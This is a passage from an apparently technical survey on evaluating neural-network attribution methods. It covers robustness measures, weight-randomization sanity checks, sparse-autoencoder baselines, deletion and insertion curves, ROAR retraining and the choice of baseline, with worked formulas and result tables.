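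Researchers have usually measured this instability by comparing attributions for inputs that lie close together. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the model may treat such inputs differently. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image, the network misclassified about half of the copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85 per cent. If the model's behaviour has changed, its explanation should change too, and a measure that penalises this counts the model's fragility as a fault of the attribution method.

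They propose to count an altered image $\tilde{x}$ as similar only if it lies within a distance $\rho$ of the original and its raw score for the predicted category is within $\delta$ of the original's. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the attributions $A(x)$ and $A(\tilde{x})$ over such images:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\,\|A(x) - A(\tilde{x})\|_2\,\big]$$

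Lower values mean greater stability. The similar images come from a separate generator network trained for each original, which takes about 46 seconds for a small picture and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the new measure on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and X-rays, using one well-trained and one poorly trained network for each. The photograph networks were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent accurate. An older measure of sensitivity ranked integrated gradients as the least stable method for the well-trained photograph network but the fourth most stable for the poorly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset, which Kiourti and colleagues take as evidence that it reflects the method rather than the model.

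The order may also be constant because the formula doesn't adjust for the size of the scores. Dividing all of a method's attributions by 100 would make it appear 100 times as stable, so methods whose scores are typically small could rank as more stable on any network. Another problem is that a network can give two inputs the same output for different reasons. For example, $\min(1, a+b)$ is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the credit belongs to $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second. The limit $\rho$ should exclude such cases, but the experiments didn't set an explicit limit. Instead, they kept the generator's images close to the original by training it on copies of the original.

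*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that a method's stability can't be separated from the model it explains. It cites research on medical images in which the most repeatable method on one network performed differently on another. The function $\min(1, a+b)$ supports this view, since gradient times input is unstable at its corner and steady wherever the function is straight. Stability is also a poor guide to faithfulness. In tests by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method, but its scores corresponded least well to the changes in output when the researchers replaced random sets of pixels with a baseline.

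## Scrambling a network's weights to see whether attribution maps change

An attribution map can be stable because it doesn't depend on the network. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, would produce the same outline of the puppy and the kitten in the photograph for every network. Viewers might still accept the outline as an explanation, since it would trace the ears and snouts. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues devised a test to detect such methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and checked whether the maps changed. The plain gradient and a method named Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM.

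### How guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM work

To compute a gradient, a program sends a signal backwards through the network, from a category's raw score to the pixels. Rectifiers act as switches on the way back. A rectifier whose output was zero blocks the signal, and one whose output was positive lets it through. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2015, also blocks the signal wherever it is negative. If a rectifier's output was $f$ and the signal arriving from above is $R$, the signal it passes down is

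$$R' = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } f > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three rectifiers output 5, 2 and 0 on the forward pass and receive signals of 3, −2 and 1 on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes down 3, −2 and 0, while guided backpropagation passes down 3, 0 and 0. Guided backpropagation drops the −2, which is evidence against the category, so its result is no longer the gradient of the score. Repeated at every layer, it gives crisp pictures of the objects in the photograph.

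Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues in 2016, works at the last layer that still has positions. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $Z$ for the number of positions. The method averages each channel's gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted activations at each position, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

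For "Labrador retriever", a floppy-ear channel might have a weight of 0.5 and a whisker channel a weight of −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 5, the map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Where they are 0 and 5, the total is −1, which the map shows as zero. The program then enlarges this coarse map and lays it over the photograph.

GoogLeNet averages over positions after its last module, so a channel's gradient at that module's output is the same at every position, and Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't change it. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map there that Olah and colleagues would get by summing activation times gradient over the channels, except that Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. This map has only 7 by 7 positions. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by enlarging the map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

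### The 2018 experiment

For natural photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. They also trained two small networks on handwritten digits and thumbnails of clothing. One was convolutional, with detectors repeated across positions as in GoogLeNet, and the other did not arrange its units by position.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomizes a network's weights in two ways. The cascading version starts at the output and works down, leaving each layer random as it moves on to the next, which takes 17 stages for Inception v3. The independent version randomizes one layer at a time and keeps all the others as trained. A separate test shuffles the labels of the digit and clothing images and trains new networks until they have memorized more than 95 per cent of the training examples. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits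 and does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps by eye and with several measures. One is Spearman's rank correlation between the pixel scores, computed both with and without their signs. Another is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern. Unrelated maps score close to zero on both measures. For example, a gradient map and random noise had a signed rank correlation of −0.0005 and an SSIM of 0.0003, averaged over 50 ImageNet photographs.

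The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did, but those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM looked much the same after the upper layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues randomized every weight in an Inception v4 network that estimated a child's age from a hand X-ray, and the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the original. They also report that some methods were insensitive to the shuffled labels.

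These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, and a small example suggests why. Take a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, a rectifier at each position, and an output that adds up all the rectifiers' outputs. Its gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the rectifier at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In a patch of even colour all the neighbouring rectifiers are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge some are on and some off, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. The outline appears even when $w$ is random, and even in the plain gradient's map. It comes from the architecture and the photograph, and viewers who see it fall on the dog's ear may credit the network with having learned about ears.

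### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

Gradient times input can also produce a map that resembles the image after the weights are scrambled, because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. For a linear model $f = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, so with random weights the gradient map is pure noise. Gradient times input gives $w_i x_i$, a noisy copy of the photograph. Black pixels with a value of zero stay at zero whatever the weights, and bright pixels tend to get large scores. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same property, since it multiplies the averaged gradient by the input.

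The result of the test can depend on whether the comparison keeps the scores' signs. If three pixels have values of 0, 1 and 10 and gradients of 2, −3 and 1, multiplying each value by its gradient gives scores of 0, −3 and 10. After randomization, the gradients might be −1, 2 and −2, which gives scores of 0, 2 and −20. Without signs, both maps rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, the order is reversed and the correlation is −1. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients fails the cascading test on unsigned scores and passes it on signed ones.

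The same thing can happen in a ranking of channels by activation times gradient, because randomizing the layers above a module doesn't change the module's activations. A channel with an activation of zero keeps a score of zero, and a very active channel is likely to stay near the top or move to the bottom.

### Noise passes, and some faithful maps cannot change much

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They ran the cascading test and a faithfulness test on three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 photographs. In the faithfulness test, they blurred the 30 regions that a map scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the cascading test, but substantially better than all three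 on the faithfulness test.

One reason lies in the measure of similarity. SSIM multiplies a factor for the average brightness of two patches by a factor for their pattern. If the patches have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and covariance $c$, the pattern factor is

$$\frac{2c + \varepsilon}{v_1 + v_2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A "method" that returned fresh random noise each time would have a covariance near zero. With both variances at 1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the pattern factor would be about 0.005, which is an almost perfect result on a test where lower is better. A method that describes the network well but keeps some of its pattern, with a covariance of 0.5, would get about 0.5. Gradients in deep rectifier networks behave much like noise, so part of their success on the test may have nothing to do with sensitivity to the weights.

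The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful map should keep much of its content too. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, an older image classifier, when they kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomized the rest. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged, they randomized single layers and found that the scores for the 1,000 categories still correlated with the originals.

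Binder and colleagues also consider a neuron whose weights are all random with a mean of zero, and where one group of inputs has activations at least five times as large as those of another group of equal size. They prove that if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has at most a 6 per cent chance of exceeding it. A faithful map will therefore tend to highlight the same active regions after randomization. They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomization affects the map at all, not how much.

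### The choice of task and two attempts at repair

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the images biased the result. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, and an ImageNet photograph usually has one centred object. A map that highlights the object is therefore roughly right for the trained network, but a network of the same design with random weights may produce the same map. The two maps then match because of the task, regardless of the attribution method.

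To separate these causes, they built tasks in which the right map is known and differs from an outline of everything in the picture. In one, a network decided whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture contained a digit and either a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy. They also placed pairs of small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a chosen set of five categories. It was about 77 per cent accurate. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and produced a clearly different map for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer guided backpropagation.

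That refutes the idea that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also concludes that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task. But Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with an entirely random one, so the finding that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the upper layers could still be true. Training on the new tasks could have changed the lower layers so that they stopped responding to the baboon, and a method that depends only on those layers would then leave it blank too. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye from a few examples, which shows that the method can succeed but not how often.

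Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) returned to both. Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the comparison between maps. Efficient MPRT replaces that comparison with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is randomized at once, on the assumption that an explanation of a random network should be more disorderly than one of a trained network. A method that returns pure noise gets no credit, because its map is about equally complex before and after. The same is true of a map that moves from the dog's ear to its tail without becoming more disorderly, even though it has clearly changed. Hedström et al. report that the variants are more reliable than the original,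 but neither removes the influence of the task.

### The same test for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since brought random baselines to language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many units in these models respond to several unrelated things, so an interface may need something clearer to display. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained model that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few learned features:

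$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction in activation space. The autoencoder's encoder computes the strengths $z_j$, most of which are zero for any one token, and its decoder stores the directions. To label a feature, a language model reads passages where the feature is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of these predictions serves as an interpretability score.

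In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score falls when the language model has learned nothing. They used 100 million tokens of text to train autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized copies of the same models. Some copies had every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance, others were randomized except for the trained input vector for each token, and others had the weights from before training began. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no word had a consistent representation. They scored 100 features per autoencoder.

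In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored relatively low. The gap narrowed as model size increased, and in the largest model the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Extending the autoencoders' training to a billion tokens gave similar results in the two model sizes where the researchers tried it.

A random network can preserve much of the structure in its input. If the input is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$ with most of $z$ at zero, multiplying it by random weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sum of the same few features in new directions. An autoencoder can recover these features, and a language model can easily describe one that fires only on the word "trainers". Heap and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but leave the question open. They did find that trained and randomized models differ in the entropy of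 a feature's activation over different tokens, which is zero if only one token activates the feature and rises as the activation spreads over more. Entropy increased from layer to layer in trained models, while in randomized ones it was generally lower and did not grow with depth. The trained models also had some features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

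*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. Each autoencoder was trained on 500 million tokens. One baseline had a decoder fixed at random directions, and another had a random encoder. In a third, called soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the paper's headline results, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a concept such as sentiment from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing other facts.

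The soft-frozen version comes closest to full training, but it is much less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training had plenty of room to find useful directions. The fully frozen versions did worse on several measures. For one type of autoencoder, they explained 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance in the activations, compared with 0.85 after full training. On the editing task, a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained version. The frozen versions were barely worse at picking out concepts, and at one setting a frozen decoder matched the trained one at 0.70.

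The experiment on artificial data is stronger evidence because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some far more frequent than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

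### Using the test to choose a replacement

A designer might want to replace activation times gradient with another method in the display that compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat". In GoogLeNet, the only weights that distinguish one category from another are in the final layer. If a method's maps stay the same when those weights are randomized, they probably depend little on which category the user asked about, and will highlight both the puppy and the kitten for either one. This is a good reason to reject the method for this display, provided that randomizing the weights changed the network's scores. It would matter less in a display that shows only which parts of a photograph activate the lower layers.

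Passing this test rules out only that the method ignores the weights. Random noise also passes, and the size of the change is not a reason to prefer one method over another. The designer could learn more by ablating channels in the scrambled network and checking whether the method's new scores predict the effects. Activation times gradient would predict these effects exactly for GoogLeNet's last module, because the module's output is still linearly related to the logits when the weights are random. A similar precaution for sparse autoencoder features is to also compute every score for a randomized language model and for a frozen autoencoder, and to count only the margin above these baselines as evidence for the features.

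## Removing the inputs that an attribution method ranks highest

A method that passes the randomization test may still rank the wrong inputs first. To check a ranking, researchers usually remove the top-ranked inputs and run the model again, as Binder and colleagues did by blurring parts of photographs. The output should fall if those inputs mattered. The result depends on what replaces the removed inputs and on how the researchers turn the new outputs into a score, and different reasonable choices can put the same methods in opposite orders.

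### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests of this kind, deletion and insertion. Deletion starts from the complete photograph and sets pixels to zero in batches, highest attribution first, until none are left. After each batch, it records the probability that the model gives to its original category. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower scores are better because a steep early drop makes the area small. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels in the same order, so a steep early rise makes the area large and higher scores are better. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applies both tests to models that locate objects, replacing the probability with the similarity between the original and the new detection.

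Write $R_k$ for the $k$ highest-ranked of $d$ inputs, $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input with everything in $R$ set to the baseline, and $x_R$ for the input with everything except $R$ set to the baseline. With equal steps, the area is close to the average height of the curve:

$$\text{Deletion} \approx \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{\setminus R_k}), \qquad \text{Insertion} \approx \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{R_k})$$

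For $f = 2a + 3b$ at $(a, b) = (10, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, removing $a$ first takes the output from 23 to 3 to 0, an average of 8.7. Removing $b$ first takes it from 23 to 20 to 0, an average of 14.3. A lower average is a better deletion score, so gradient times input, which ranks $a$ first, scores better than the plain gradient, which ranks $b$ first. The score depends only on the order in which inputs are removed, so a method could get the size of every contribution wrong and still get the best possible score.

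On real images, the two tests can favour different methods. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) includes an ImageNet comparison in which RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the tests, hides random parts of the photograph and credits each pixel with the average output when that pixel is visible. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the category's score back through the layers, scored only 0.28 on insertion. On deletion, where lower scores are better, it did better than RISE, scoring 0.014 against 0.044.

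### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

An explanation can also be a set of inputs without scores, such as the words in a film review that led a classifier to call it positive. Researchers call such a set a rationale. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two criteria for rationales that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when one removes the rationale $R$, and sufficiency is the fall when one keeps only the rationale:

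$$\text{COMP}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{SUFF}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

High comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the rationale alone nearly preserves the output.

The function $\min(1, a+b)$ at (1, 1), one of the two worked by hand earlier, shows how these criteria can conflict. Suppose the explanation is "$a$ alone" and the baseline is zero. Keeping only $a$ leaves the output at 1, so the sufficiency score is 0, the best possible here. Removing $a$ also leaves the output at 1, because $b$ is still there, so the comprehensiveness score is 0, the worst possible here. For the product $ab$ at (2, 3), the same explanation has the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness, because the output falls to 0 both when only $a$ is kept and when $a$ is removed.

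Sufficiency tests whether $a$ is enough to produce the output, which is true of the first function and false of the second. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output needs $a$, which is false of the first and true of the second. The two criteria therefore disagree on both functions without any measurement error. A rationale that lists both inputs does well on both criteria for both functions, but listing every input nearly always does well, so a fair comparison needs to fix the length of the rationale.

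Yeh and colleagues proposed a criterion for numerical scores in 2019. Let $\phi$ be the list of attributions and $I$ a random change that one subtracts from the input. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that occurs:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better. Unlike deletion, infidelity depends on the size of the scores, but the user has to choose which changes $I$ to try. For $\min(1, a+b)$ at (1, 1), if $I$ removes one input at a time, the output never changes, so the scores (0, 0) from gradient times input have an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5) have 0.25. If $I$ always removes both inputs together, the output falls by 1, so the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0, while (0, 0) has 1.

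### Images unlike any in the training data

Ordinary classifiers are not trained on photographs with most of their pixels painted grey. If the output falls when pixels are removed, the cause may be the missing information or the strangeness of the altered image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information a classifier needs, but the original network could not use it.

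If removing pixels at random greatly reduces a network's accuracy, almost any ranking looks good, which makes attribution methods hard to compare. In experiments by Hooker and colleagues, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work when the network stayed fixed.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues created a benchmark based on retraining called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). For each attribution method, they computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better method, since a good method should identify the pixels whose removal reduces accuracy most. They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels and trained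 five networks each time.

Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on images from ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of 101 kinds of dish) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). Besides the three basic methods, they tested SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies of each image, and two variants. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. As controls they used a random ranking and a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector), neither of which uses the network. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained on images with 90 per cent of the pixels removed.

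| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradient | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad of gradient | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

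All three basic methods did worse than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level of removal, but in their figures guided backpropagation narrowly beat the random ranking on all three datasets when 10 per cent of the pixels were removed. Plain SmoothGrad did no better overall than the basic methods. When SmoothGrad was applied to gradients on Birdsnap, networks trained without the 90 per cent of pixels it ranked highest were still 65.02 per cent accurate, barely below the original accuracy.

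The basic methods fail partly because they rank pixels by signed scores. A pixel with a score of −3 may affect the output more than one with a score of 1, but this ranking removes it last. Squaring the scores corrects this, and it made all three basic methods perform slightly better than random. Squaring cannot explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and Hooker and colleagues did not explain them either. They did notice that both methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

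*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports broadly similar results from a later ROAR run on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and the paper's own method did much better, and smoothing the maps from the paper's method improved its results further.

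### The retrained model is a different model

*GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, while the user wanted an explanation of the original network. ROAR therefore mostly indicates how well a method finds the important features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that if accuracy drops by more than it does for random removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the inputs were uninformative or other inputs contain the same information. They suggest detecting such redundancy by removing more and more inputs until accuracy falls sharply.

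Their own test on artificial data shows why this reply is incomplete. They generated 16 inputs as

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

where $z$, $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are random and the task is to tell whether $z$ is positive. Only four entries of $a$ differ from zero, so only four inputs carry information about $z$, while all 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve uninformative inputs first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining it held until those twelve inputs, 75 per cent of the total, were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR.

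But a least-squares fit will almost always give the twelve inputs nonzero weights, because they reveal $\eta$ and so help to cancel it from the other four. The original model did depend on them, but the retrained model cancels the noise using the four informative inputs alone. ROAR therefore correctly identifies where the dataset holds information on $z$ but misidentifies which inputs the original model used.

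*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a drop in accuracy can mislead too. In its example, an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label always equals the first pixel. An attribution map correctly marks whichever pixel the model relies on. Replacing every map with one that always marks the first pixel leaves the maps with no information about the model. The ROAR score still improves, because removing the marked pixel now always removes the information needed to predict the label.

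Song and his co-authors then looked for the same effect in real images. The data processing inequality implies that blurring an attribution map without using the model cannot add information about the model. They blurred nine kinds of map on three image datasets at three levels of removal, which gave 81 comparisons. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and a filter that spreads each local maximum improved it in 74. The two filters also helped in 78 and 76 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of ROAR that other researchers had designed to reduce such distortions. More blurring did not clearly help Grad-CAM's maps, probably because they are already coarse.

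The reason seems to be how the removed pixels are arranged. A network can often reconstruct isolated pixels from their neighbours, but not a solid block. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing half of the pixels at random left accuracy at 70.99 per cent, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it at 28.15 per cent. Some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore come from removing pixels in clumps. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how rough the maps are alongside ROAR scores. Comparing each method with random maps of equal smoothness would be a better precaution, because randomly scattered pixels are too weak a control for a method that removes whole objects.

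### Changing the baseline changes the ranking

Without retraining, researchers can test the network they want to explain, but the result depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) computed deletion and insertion scores for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet using 11 baselines. Some used a fixed colour, such as black or the dataset's average colour. Others used noise, shuffled the pixels or scrambled the image's frequencies. The deletion experiment covered about 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 photographs, and the insertion experiment covered 14,000 explanations.

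Deletion's ranking of methods changed so much with the baseline that a researcher could choose a baseline to favour a particular method. Insertion's rankings were much steadier. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the network, using the distance between the network's internal activations for that image and for the closest training image. They found that 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images close to it. A deletion curve is highest at the start, when the photograph is nearly intact. An insertion curve starts from the baseline alone, so the score largely reflects how quickly restoring pixels makes the image familiar to the network again. Insertion's steadier rankings therefore don't show that it is the more accurate test.

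On a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, Picard and colleagues found deletion as unreliable as before and insertion less stable. They also tested a proposal by Blücher and colleagues to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, which Blücher and colleagues had found gave more stable results. With ten baselines and 12 attribution methods, the rankings still changed. Picard and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests had left out the baselines that remove the most information.

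The instability occurs even in a linear model. If the weights are $w_i$, setting input $x_i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best deletion order starts with the largest product. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, single ablation and RISE all give this order. If removal instead means adding random noise between 0 and 1, the expected change is $w_i/2$, whatever the value of $x_i$. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank by weight, are then optimal.

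Their proof of this second result contains a sign error. In the example $2a + 3b$ at (10, 1), adding the noise to $b$ first raises the expected output from 23 to 24.5, while adding it to $a$ first raises it only to 24. A lower curve scores better on deletion, so the gradient's order, which puts $b$ first, is the worse one. It would be the best order if the noise lay between −1 and 0. The broader point still holds, because the best order depends on $w_i x_i$ under one baseline and on $w_i$ alone under the other. Han and colleagues found a matching pattern in their life-expectancy experiment.

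### A baseline made by feature visualization

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information while keeping the image close to the training data. None of the 11 baselines did both. Those that removed more information, as measured by the drop in the network's raw scores, also moved the images further from the training data. Some baselines did not work as empty inputs, because the network classified images made entirely of them with high confidence.

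Filling the gap with a realistic generated background has a different problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map marks the snow, the program removes it, and the image generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the image. The prediction doesn't change, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

Their remedy uses feature visualization. Instead of an image that activates a unit strongly, Picard and colleagues look for one that activates nothing in the penultimate layer. They treat an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase, fix the magnitudes $r$ at their averages over a dataset, and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

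$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image and $f_\ell$ gives the activations of the penultimate layer. If these activations reach zero, the category scores depend only on the last layer's biases. Each network needs its own baseline image, and these images differ greatly.

The new baseline gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data than the other baselines. That result is about the images and doesn't show whether the resulting rankings of attribution methods are more accurate. The activations are near zero only for the complete baseline image, but the deletion test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, which can create new edges and activate units that the complete image doesn't. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that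 the optimization may miss the best solution, which would make the score depend partly on how well the feature visualization worked.

### Writing the criteria in one form

Shanklin and colleagues ask why there are so many criteria and what could justify choosing one. They cover criteria that keep the model fixed, which excludes ROAR, and write each of them in the same form:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; f)\big]$$

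For an explanation $e$, the distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ to compare with the original, the assessment rule $\ell$ determines which model responses support the explanation, and the aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. Comprehensiveness compares the original only with the input without the rationale and assesses the fall in the output, so there is nothing to combine. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, deletion averages the same assessment over rationales of increasing length. Infidelity draws random changes to the input and assesses the squared error of the predicted effect.

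Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They then prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. Their example model has four inputs, all equal to 1, a baseline of zero and an output of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The first attribution in the table matches these drops exactly. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two highest-scoring inputs.

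| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | inputs 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | inputs 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | inputs 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is best on one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but its two top-ranked inputs produce an output of only 1 by themselves, while inputs 3 and 4 produce 6. Removing an input always lowers the output, so the reversals don't depend on an erratic model. The example proves that reversals are possible but doesn't show how common they are. The ImageNet scores for RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation show that at least one occurs in practice.

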